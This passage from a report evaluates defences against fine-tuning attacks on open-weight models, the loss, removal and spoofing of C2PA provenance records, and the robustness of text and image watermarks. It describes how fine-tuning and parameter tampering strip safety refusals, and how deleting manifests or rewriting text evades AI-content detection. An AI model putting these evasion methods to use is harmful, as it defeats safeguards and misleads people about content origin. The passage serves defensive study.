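A filter removes documents, so it works best when the dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small number of them and the model can do without the rest of their contents. For example, a model is unlikely to work out how a particular virus mutates from unrelated documents, and most users will never need those facts.

General tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, do not depend on rare facts, and a model can learn them from a few examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering out toxic text has not worked nearly as well. Some models trained without such text were easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained with it, and O'Brien and colleagues found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better. A model may need training on some harmful material to recognise it.

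Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic does not. A plausible explanation is that a model can use the surrounding science to fill in a small gap. The details of the filter also matter. They cite a test in which filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to tell why.

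Hacking is a hard case because the skills for attacking software overlap with those for writing and repairing it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did not want to extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) links the decision to growing fear that more autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

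Moonshot tested how often the model could exploit real flaws in software. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so most of the improvement in hacking remained despite the filter, presumably because it came from getting better at programming in general.

K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about cyberattacks, whereas the models in the biology experiment were trained from scratch. Moonshot reports that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so someone looking for a capable hacking model could download that one instead. Moonshot's decision was still responsible, and it probably made the model a little less useful to criminals, but it did not make the model as safe as the biology results might lead people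 to hope. The scores also apply to the model as Moonshot released it, not to a copy fine-tuned on hacking material.

### How the defences did in outside tests

Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Part of this gap comes from the difference in units, since a step usually uses several examples. Units do not explain the whole gap, however, because the 5,000 reported for TAR were steps, not examples.

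A defence can easily be tuned to the attacks its developers already know about, even when they test it carefully. Whenever Tamirisa and colleagues found a new attack that broke an early version of TAR, they added it to their collection. Yet Zloczower and colleagues describe an earlier re-test of TAR and RepNoise in which fairly ordinary changes, such as a different random starting point or different training data, overturned the original conclusions.

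TamperBench tested a TAR version of Llama 3 8B released by the method's developers. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered harmfulness under the most damaging attack by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Of this loss, 8 percentage points came from failing to give answers in the requested form, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept such a large loss of ability for a fairly small gain in safety, and they could probably do about as well by releasing a much smaller model.

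Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings the defences' developers recommended. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two defences cut the Llama models' general test scores to below 0.10, yet attackers could still make these models harmful. The other four defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models.

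Results were better against weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the training data, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. On one Qwen model, one of these defences, Booster, then reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences. A defence like Booster could be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and can limit what its customers do, but it is much less useful for an open-weight model.

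TamperBench measures refusals, and TAR's most impressive results were for dangerous knowledge. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tested it on that. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps, stopping every 100 steps to calculate:

tamper resistance = (1 − accuracy on dangerous biology) × general ability

They then combined the results over the whole attack, so a defence that fails late scores higher than one that fails early. The multiplication gives a low score to a model that is safe only because it is useless.

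The TAR model came last. Averaged over the attack, its safety score was very high, at 0.917, but its general ability was only 0.144. The safety score means that it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. A model that had merely forgotten its biology would get about 25% by guessing, so this one was probably failing to give usable answers. The model with the best overall score, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, had no special defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully produced training data may explain this, which would fit the findings on filtering, but they did not test it. With only 100 questions per test, small differences between the models mean little.

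### What happens when the attacker keeps going

An attacker who fails after 500 training steps can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues studied this by applying six defences to four open-weight models and attacking each defended model at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run went through the same 9,000 harmful examples three times. They kept the rest of the attack fixed so that any failure of a defence would be due to longer training and not to a cleverer method.

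All 72 runs made the model more harmful. The average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was only 0.022, which hardly counts as a failure of the defence. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, at about the same point as in an undefended model. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

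The results varied more on other models. These four runs all used the highest training speed:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451, 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574, 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241 | 0.455, 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425, 0.378 |

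With Vaccine, the attacker ended up with a more harmful and more capable model. CTRAP should have ruined the model, but general ability fell only modestly. VAA did better, leaving the attacker with a badly damaged model on Qwen3 and keeping harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr. But it would also leave the developer with a much less capable model, because Zephyr scored 0.664 for general ability without the defense and started at 0.425 with it.

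Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples, so some individual figures could be flukes. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Their test did not include TAR or data filtering, so it provides no direct evidence about either.

### Attacks that skip training

An attacker may not need fine-tuning. If a safeguard leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and only makes it hard to reach by training, the attacker can look for another way to reach it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two simple, well-known forms of tampering that involve no further training. Against models with TAR or SEAM, the success rate rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. TAR generally held up better than SEAM, which had hardly any effect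 in the worst cases.

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence based on the same principle as TAR. It simulates one of these cheaper attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, and developers can add it to existing defences. It cut the attacks' success rates by 10–20%, but many of the attacks still work. A wider problem with this kind of training is that each new type of attack seems to need its own countermeasure.

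*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reached a similar result with three other models, including one that its developers had made safer during pretraining and one with a self-destructing safeguard. All became substantially more harmful under attacks that did not change their parameters. The paper recommends using several layers of safeguards and testing models before release against attacks through prompts and internal signals, as well as through parameter changes. This seems right, because an attacker will usually try the easiest method first.

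### Whether a small cost is worth imposing

No safeguard makes tampering impossible, and researchers disagree about whether raising its cost achieves anything if the cost is still low. If a defence raises the cost of removing a safeguard from five dollars to fifty, it will deter very few people who want to do harm.

Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt whether developers can yet make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier. O'Brien and colleagues, whose defence lasted longest, agree that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. The longest attacks O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which is well within the means of a small company or a determined individual.

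Tamirisa and colleagues are more optimistic about the value of resisting a limited attack. They assume an attacker who will run perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 steps but will not spend a significant fraction of what it cost to train the model, since at that point the attacker could train a new model without safeguards. But the range between those two amounts is enormous, and a defence that holds for only 5,000 steps leaves most of it unprotected.

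O'Brien and colleagues have a better argument for filtering, which is that computing may not be an attacker's main expense. Restoring the missing knowledge also takes good training material. The public biology collection they used has 24,453 documents, and its makers spent more than $200,000 producing it along with related collections and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think a comparable effort could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. Because they had the collection ready to use, their 10,000 steps probably understate the difficulty of the whole job.

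This argument works for missing knowledge but not for refusals. Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing doesn't need rare documents, because large public collections of harmful questions and answers already exist. Making modification harder therefore seems most worthwhile when the knowledge is scarce and the model never had it, and least worthwhile when the model has the knowledge and training only suppresses it.

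An attacker who has the right documents may not need to train a model on them to supply knowledge it lacks. The attacker can put them in the prompt instead, as the test with the paper summaries showed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model has to look something up, its user could have looked it up too, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than other people at finding and using technical information, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that had never been trained on biology would be a poorer assistant even with a search engine. They know of no study that has tested this directly in large models.

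## How signed provenance records are lost or removed

Unlike removing a safeguard from a model, removing a signed provenance record from a picture takes almost no skill or computing power, because the record is only metadata in the file. Cryptography makes it hard to alter a C2PA record, or manifest, without anyone noticing, but it doesn't keep the manifest attached to the picture.

### What the record contains

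Suppose someone uses one of OpenAI's tools to make a picture of a flooded street. The tool adds a manifest to the file. C2PA (2025), the coalition that maintains the standard of the same name, explains that every manifest has three parts:

1. Assertions are statements about the file. C2PA defines 20 standard kinds and requires two of them in every manifest: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash of the file. For the flooded street, the assertions would also give an AI model as the source.
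2. The claim lists the assertions and connects them to whoever signs the manifest.
3. The signature covers the claim, and through it the assertions.

If someone later edits the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software can add a new manifest that lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". A file can build up a history this way, with gaps wherever someone used software that doesn't support the standard.

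A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common method, "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. OpenAI's tool hashes the bytes of the picture file, except for the part that holds the manifest, because the manifest has to contain the hash. If somebody moved the manifest to a different picture, the hash would not match that picture.

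Without the signature, a forger could change the picture, calculate a new hash and write it into the manifest. OpenAI calculates the signature from the claim using a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. An outside authority issues a certificate identifying the public key's owner, and C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts.

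The certificate identifies the software or device that made the record, not the person who used it. A newspaper that wants to put its own name to a picture adds a separate signed statement of identity.

### What a checker verifies

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes what a program does to check a C2PA record:

1. It looks for a signed manifest.
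2. It confirms the signature, and that the signer's certificate is on a trusted list.
3. It calculates the file's hash again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

If the picture of the flooded street passes the check, a viewer can conclude that OpenAI's software signed its provenance record and that the picture has not changed since. Passing does not establish that the statements in the record are true.

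A manifest may be missing, may no longer match the file, or may pass every check and still contain a false statement.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

A signature exposes changes to a provenance record because a checker can compare the two. If someone deletes the manifest, which holds both, the checker has nothing to compare, and the file looks just like one that never had a manifest. C2PA acknowledges that its technology does not protect against complete removal.

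A missing record would be informative only if nearly all genuine pictures had one, and at present hardly any do. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, runs a project called Metawatch that checks images on news websites. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page shows that 15 of the 6,845 images in the 1 July 2026 run had a manifest, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 came from the IPTC's own website, and without them the share is 0.16%. The figure had risen from 0.09% in May. Metawatch cannot detect how many of the other images once had a manifest and lost it, but in either case a reader has no record to check.

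In its guide for publishers, the IPTC (2026) hopes that the absence of C2PA data will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. More than 99% of the news images in the IPTC's own sample would be suspect under that rule today. The rule would also be unfair to people who film abuses on ordinary phones, a case that Young and colleagues raise. Even if most cameras signed their pictures, a missing record would mean little as long as websites kept deleting the records.

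### Why platforms discard records

When someone uploads the picture of the flooded street to a social network, the network usually makes several copies in different sizes to suit different screens. Each copy is a new file, which lacks the manifest unless the software carries it over. If the software carries the manifest over unchanged, the hash no longer matches the resized picture. C2PA describes such losses as routine on platforms that do not support its standard.

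Some systems delete metadata on purpose to make files smaller and to protect the privacy of users who would not think to clear it themselves. The IPTC calls C2PA metadata "removable by design" because making it permanent could cause compatibility problems and take control away from users.

News organisations may delete provenance records to protect sources and staff. C2PA lets publishers redact sensitive details in a record, but few tools support this properly yet. The IPTC therefore advises publishers to delete all existing C2PA data before publication and sign a new manifest that contains only what they are willing to vouch for. This also removes the picture's earlier history, so readers have to trust the publisher about it.

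All of this loss is technically avoidable, and the main obstacle is the work required to prevent it. A platform could sign a new manifest for each resized copy, and publishers can configure most delivery networks to preserve metadata.

A platform can also read a manifest before discarding it. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" icon on pictures with a valid record, and users can click it to see which tool made the picture. But the displayed copy no longer contains the record, so people who save it and websites that receive it can't check the record themselves.

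### How often platforms label AI images

Most viewers will never open a manifest, so they rely on the platform to read it and add a label. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms do this, using more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Alexios Mantzarlis, who ran the test, posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

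An analysis by the IPTC (2026) of which signals each platform seems to read helps explain the results. Google and OpenAI put the information in a C2PA manifest. Meta's AI tool put it in an unsigned metadata field that the IPTC had defined years earlier for photographs.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled | C2PA manifest | IPTC field |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read | Not read |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read from OpenAI, not from Google | Read |
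| YouTube | About 50% | Read from OpenAI | Not read |
| TikTok | About a third | Read, at least in some cases | Not read |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Apparently not read | Read |

LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google, whose manifests were more complex. Each platform missed one of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%. In many of these failures, the information was still in the file, but the platform did not check for it or could not interpret it. The IPTC recommends that AI companies use both methods, which would take little effort and fix much of the problem.

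The rates had improved since Indicator's first audit, published in October 2025. In that audit, platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or about 33%. Every platform except Instagram did better in the second audit.

In a later and larger study, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that contained standard provenance signals, and they commonly removed the signals afterward. The 61% figure is not directly comparable with Indicator's because the tools and platforms differed.

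Nobody tried to hide anything in these tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues also had experts examine 500 real posts from a larger collection on AI and on subjects that EU law treats as risks to society. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified in those risk areas, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Some may have come from tools that add no marks, and others may have lost their marks before anyone posted them.

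### Records that no longer match

Of the 15 manifests that Metawatch found, 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate and one no longer matched its image. In the mismatched file, the signature was still good, but the image's bytes had changed after signing. The IPTC says the usual cause is a delivery network that recompresses the image.

A viewer learns more from a mismatch than from a missing record, because a mismatch shows that the picture once had a signed record and that something changed later. The checker can't identify what changed or whether the change was malicious, because recompressing the picture of the flooded street and adding a body to the water would both change the hash.

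A mismatch between a picture and its signed record is unlikely to expose a competent forger, because deleting the record raises less suspicion than leaving a broken one. Most mismatches people find will probably be accidental.

### Valid records with false statements

A signature shows who made a statement, but C2PA says explicitly that its system doesn't assess whether the statement is true. A camera can produce a misleading record without any tampering. C2PA gives the example of a photograph of a high-definition television screen. The camera correctly signs what came through its lens, but a viewer may take the scene for a real event.

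Young and colleagues also describe how someone could make a real event look fake. The person uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph. The tool signs a record correctly stating that AI modified the picture, but a website reduces this record to a label reading "AI". Young and colleagues recommend that websites show a small copy of the original and mark the area that changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. This seems a better use of C2PA than a bare label, though it requires platforms to keep details that they now usually discard.

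A signer can also mislead by omission, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that an image came from AI. If someone opens the image of the flooded street in an editing program, makes a small change and exports it, the new manifest might describe only a human edit. That description is accurate but incomplete, and a viewer would reasonably assume that a person had taken the photograph.

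### Checking the record against the watermark

An image can also have a watermark in its pixels, which usually survives ordinary editing. The image of the flooded street could then have both a watermark that identifies it as AI-made and a valid manifest that mentions only a human editor, and each would pass its own test. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced 500 such images and knew of no working system that compared the two signals.

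A public C2PA checking website reported a watermarked AI image as AI-made when it carried an honest manifest. When the same image carried the misleading manifest, the website reported a human edit and did not mention AI. Its only warning in both cases was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the research team's certificate.

The remedy that Nemecek and colleagues propose is to run both tests and compare the answers:

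| Valid manifest | AI watermark | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing about where the image came from |
| No | Yes | AI probably made the image, but its history is unknown |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two signals agree |
| Yes, but it does not disclose AI | Yes | The two signals conflict, and someone should investigate |

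The watermark in their test contained 256 bits. The detector reported a watermark if it read at least 75% of the bits correctly. An image without the watermark should score about 50% by chance, and the unmarked images averaged 50.2%. If the bits behave like coin tosses, 75% is eight standard deviations above the average, so false alarms should be extremely rare.

Nemecek and colleagues tried the method on 3,500 image files in seven groups of 500. One group had neither a watermark nor a manifest, one had only a watermark, one had a watermark and an honest manifest, and four had a watermark and a misleading manifest. In three of those four groups, the researchers had compressed the images, cropped them or imitated the effect of a screenshot before signing. The method classified all 3,500 files correctly. Even after this processing, the detector read at least 90% of the watermark's bits in every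 image.

The perfect score mostly shows that one strong watermark survived some mild processing, since comparing the two signals is simple once both are readable. Nemecek and colleagues controlled both the signing and the detection, used only one kind of watermark, and did not try the method on a social network. They also did not test images with a valid manifest and no watermark. They call this combination "authenticated content", which is too generous, because it includes AI images with a false manifest that never had a watermark or had it removed. They recognise that losing the watermark may be more dangerous than a conflict between the signals, since no comparison can then reveal the problem.

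A conflict between the provenance record and the watermark also doesn't show which is wrong. An editor may have left out the AI origin by accident, or a hostile person may have added a watermark to a real photograph. It is sensible to have a person look at the image instead of automatically labeling it fake.

Nemecek and colleagues call the gap technically straightforward to close. This is probably right for a company that checks its own watermark. Building a general checker is harder because, as the IPTC points out, most watermarking systems are proprietary and there will always be many of them. Companies also have a reason to restrict access to their detectors, since attackers can use the results to learn how to defeat the watermark. Shared systems would help. For example, OpenAI has announced that it will use Google's watermark, SynthID, alongside C2PA, so one detector could cover both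 companies' images.

Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could also require editing software to look for an existing watermark before it signs a new manifest. This would prevent many accidental omissions but would not affect people who use software that does not follow the rule.

### Security flaws in the standard

A signed record is useful only if the checks on it are reliable. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, outside researchers Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA specification, several checking programs and the product certification scheme. They concluded that C2PA achieved neither of its two stated security goals, which are to detect tampering with the record and changes to the protected part of the file.

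If a signing key is stolen or misused, the issuing authority can revoke its certificate, but C2PA made checking for revocation optional. It did so to protect privacy, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that checkers could instead download lists of revoked certificates, which would reveal much less. Optional checking has already caused trouble. After a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still showed the signature as valid, another checker showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

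Someone could also replace a manifest's timestamp without detection. An outside authority can issue a timestamp to certify when a manifest existed, but nothing in the signed data referred to it. Replacing the timestamp could make an old photograph appear to show a current event.

The hash may also not cover every part of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left a photograph's location unprotected so that users could remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and a certified checker accepted the file and displayed the false location.

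Other records fail verification even though nobody has altered them. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, partly because certificates expire. C2PA's remedy for expiry is a trusted timestamp, which the signer has to remember to add while the certificate is still valid. Such failures matter for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

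The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, adopted some of the team's suggestions. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. In July, the IPTC told publishers that recent versions had addressed the issues found in early ones. This appears too reassuring, because the IPTC cites secure timestamps as an example, while unreliable revocation checks and checkers that contradict each other are separate problems.

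Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. This advice is reasonable where a forged record could do great damage. The flaws matter less when a platform only wants to label images from companies that disclose their use of AI. Someone who wants to avoid that label can delete the manifest, which is easier than forging a timestamp.

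### Recovering a lost record

C2PA's answer to deletion is to keep a second copy of the manifest somewhere else. It calls the result a durable credential. For the flooded street, it would work like this:

1. OpenAI's tool signs the manifest as before and also stores a copy in an online database.
2. The tool puts an identifying number in the picture as a watermark, or calculates a fingerprint from the picture's appearance.
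3. A social network resizes the picture and drops the attached manifest.
4. A checker finds no manifest, so it reads the watermark or calculates the fingerprint again.
5. It uses the result to find the stored copy.

Unlike the exact hash in the manifest, this kind of fingerprint changes little or not at all when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so the checker can find near matches. Because the fingerprint adds nothing to the picture, nobody can strip it out, though someone can alter the picture enough to prevent a match.

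However, two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any record found this way. The IPTC suggests storing a small copy of the original to make that review easier. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful for investigators but unsuitable for giving the public a confident answer, and they warn that storage becomes expensive on a large scale.

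A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than an attached one. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 justified high confidence. These all came down to two situations: either the attached manifest passed every check, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose exact hash still matched the file. (The 60 combinations are not equally common, so this does not mean that a third of real images would pass.)

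Resizing is the most ordinary cause of loss, and it tends to produce a recovered record that Young and colleagues would not show to the public. A resized picture will not match the exact hash, so the checker cannot rule out that somebody made other changes to it. This caution makes sense for a photograph offered as proof of an event, but it seems too strict for a simple notice that an image probably came from an AI tool, provided the notice makes the uncertainty clear.

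C2PA does not run a central database of provenance records, so other operators must run their own, and each can set its own policies on privacy and how long it keeps records. If an operator shuts down, a surviving watermark may no longer lead to a record.

Durable credentials should help most with accidental loss. The IPTC warns that they will never give perfect protection against malicious people, and Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Durable credentials also can't recover a record that an image never had, as when someone generates it by running an open-weight model with a program that adds no marks.

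## What invisible watermarks can and cannot survive

A watermark can survive a screenshot or copy-and-paste that strips out a C2PA manifest, but it holds much less information than the manifest, often little more than a sign that a particular company's AI was involved. Image watermarks now survive most ordinary handling, while text watermarks weaken quickly with editing. Neither kind reliably survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

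### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several good choices for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally settles the choice. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence many such choices. Readers can't see the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it. The company that runs the model usually keeps the key to itself.

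*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple version called the green-list scheme. Before the model chooses each word, a program uses the key and the last few words to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". It then slightly raises the model's scores for the green words, so they appear more often. The list changes from word to word, so no particular word becomes suspiciously common.

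The detector does not need the model. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, it uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position, counts the green words and calculates:

z = (g − pT) / √(p(1 − p)T)

T is the number of words tested, g is the number of those that were green, and p is the share expected to be green by chance. The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation.

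Suppose a passage has 200 words and half the vocabulary is green at each word. A human writer who knows nothing about the lists would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the passage has 130, its z-score is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. If someone then rewrites part of it and the count falls to 112, the z-score drops to about 1.7. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag the original and miss the rewritten version.

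Lowering the threshold to catch the rewritten version would cause too many false alarms. A z-score of 4 or more should occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000, according to *REMARK-LLM* (2023), but a z-score of 1.7 or more would occur in over 4% of human-written passages.

A partial rewrite can bring the count down to about 112. Each green list depends on the preceding words, so changing one word also spoils the test for the words just after it. If the list depends on two preceding words, a position keeps its signal only when all three words are unchanged. After someone changes a random quarter of the words, about 42% of positions (0.75³) keep their signal, and the number of extra green words falls from 30 to about 13.

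Marks in short passages are harder to detect for a similar reason. If 65% of the words are green, as in the original passage, z is 0.3 × √T, so doubling the score takes four times as much text. A 50-word passage would score about 2.1 and an 800-word one about 8.5. A developer can strengthen the mark by favouring green words more heavily, but this makes the writing less natural.

### Text watermarks in commercial products

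Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method draws candidate words from the model's own probabilities, then uses a key to choose among them in a small tournament. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves look as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise them later. Google tested the method on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

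OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits the key's influence on each word in proportion to how uncertain the model is about what comes next. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) sets out the mathematics and concludes that this design makes detection harder.

All of these methods work only where the model has several reasonable options. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one sensible answer, so a watermark has no choice to influence. For this reason, Anthropic expects watermarks to be weaker in code and factual passages.

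OpenAI's test results show how much detection depends on a passage's length and subject. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. These figures use a target false-alarm rate of 1%, which is much looser than the threshold of 4 in the example above.

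A detected mark shows that the model probably chose many of the words, but not that it wrote the piece. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of a press office that uses Claude only to clean up, translate or format a release that a person drafted. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes too few words to leave a detectable mark. That is reasonable for proofreading, but Claude chooses every word of a translation. If a person wrote a release in French and Claude translated it, the English version could therefore carry as strong a mark as a release Claude wrote from scratch.

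### Why false alarms are more common than advertised

A company's advertised false-alarm rate of 1% may be an average over all the keys it could have chosen. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, for an average of 1%. A company that picked one of the bad keys would wrongly flag a tenth of human writing for as long as it used that key.

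They tested the main methods with 1,000 keys each and found that this happens in practice. OpenAI's detector is not public, so they rebuilt it from the company's technical report. The rebuilt detector's average false-alarm rate stayed near 1%, but the rate for some keys was well above that.

The operator of the SynthID text detector sets its threshold using a sample of unmarked text, which works only if later text resembles the sample. When Dao and colleagues tested the detector on Python code, every key exceeded the advertised false positive rate. In the worst cases across their text and image tests, the rate passed 40%. Google has not published the exact detector it uses, so its own rates may differ, but a school or employer cannot check.

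*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the simple z-test also produces more false alarms than the formula predicts. Repeated phrases can make this worse because the test counts the same lucky match several times, so Dao and colleagues counted each pair of consecutive words only once.

The remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging text. Suppose a company will accept an overall risk of 1%. It can allow a 0.5% chance of having picked a bad key and a 0.5% false-alarm rate with a good one. It then multiplies the two and flags only text whose score would arise by chance at most 0.0025% of the time, or once in 40,000. If the average false-alarm rate over all keys is that low, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since a larger share would push the average above 0.0025%. In the green-list scheme, this means raising the threshold for z from about 2.3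 to about 4.1.

With the stricter threshold, detectors miss more marked passages, but only slightly more for most methods. This change does not fix a detector whose threshold comes from a sample, as SynthID's apparently does. Dao and colleagues advise against using such detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm. This is good advice for universities and courts, but a platform that only wants to estimate how much AI text it receives can tolerate more errors.

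### How image watermarks balance competing demands

A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does, because small changes to millions of pixels can be invisible. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID watermark by October 2025. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one neural network, the encoder, adds the mark to a finished picture and another, the decoder, checks for it.

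Google trains the encoder and decoder networks together. The encoder marks a picture, a program distorts it, for example by cropping or compressing it, and the decoder classifies it as marked or unmarked. Training reduces the decoder's mistakes while limiting how much the marked picture may differ from the original. The networks therefore learn patterns that people can't see and common distortions don't destroy.

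A stronger watermark pattern survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer hidden message is harder to recover intact. The decoder gives each picture a score, and lowering the score needed for a positive result catches more damaged marks but also flags more unmarked pictures. Logos, sketches and other images with large plain areas are especially hard to mark because they have little texture in which to hide a pattern. A company can choose to leave them unmarked.

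Gowal and colleagues didn't trust automatic measures of image quality, so they relied on people. During development, staff compared each picture with and without its watermark and tried to pick out the marked one. The team wanted staff to be right 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing. For the published results, outside raters looked for visible flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images and noticed fewer added by SynthID than by any competing system.

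The team then applied 30 kinds of everyday edits to 10,000 photographs, with the detectors set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images. The table gives the share of marked images that four of the systems still detected, rounded to the nearest percentage point except for SynthID. The second column is for edits of random strength, the third is for each kind of edit at its most severe, and the last is for severe combinations of edits only.

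| Watermark | Random strength | Most severe | Severe combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID (partner version) | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27% |

StegaStamp withstood noise and compression almost perfectly but did badly against rotation, cropping and similar changes. Raters also noticed its marks most often. SynthID was the only system that did well in every category without visibly harming the pictures.

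These results are impressive, but Google was testing its own product, and the tests covered ordinary editing, not attacks. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a social network that checked 100 million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

The rate may be higher for unusual pictures. Dao and colleagues found that many keys for two other image watermarks, Meta's Stable Signature and VideoSeal, exceeded their advertised rates on chest X-rays or screenshots of web pages. They did not test SynthID for images, but Gowal and colleagues favour setting its thresholds from a sample of images, the approach that failed for text when the material changed. Gowal and colleagues note that an operator can update the sample, though this would help only after someone notices the problem.

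### Which products carry watermarks in late 2026

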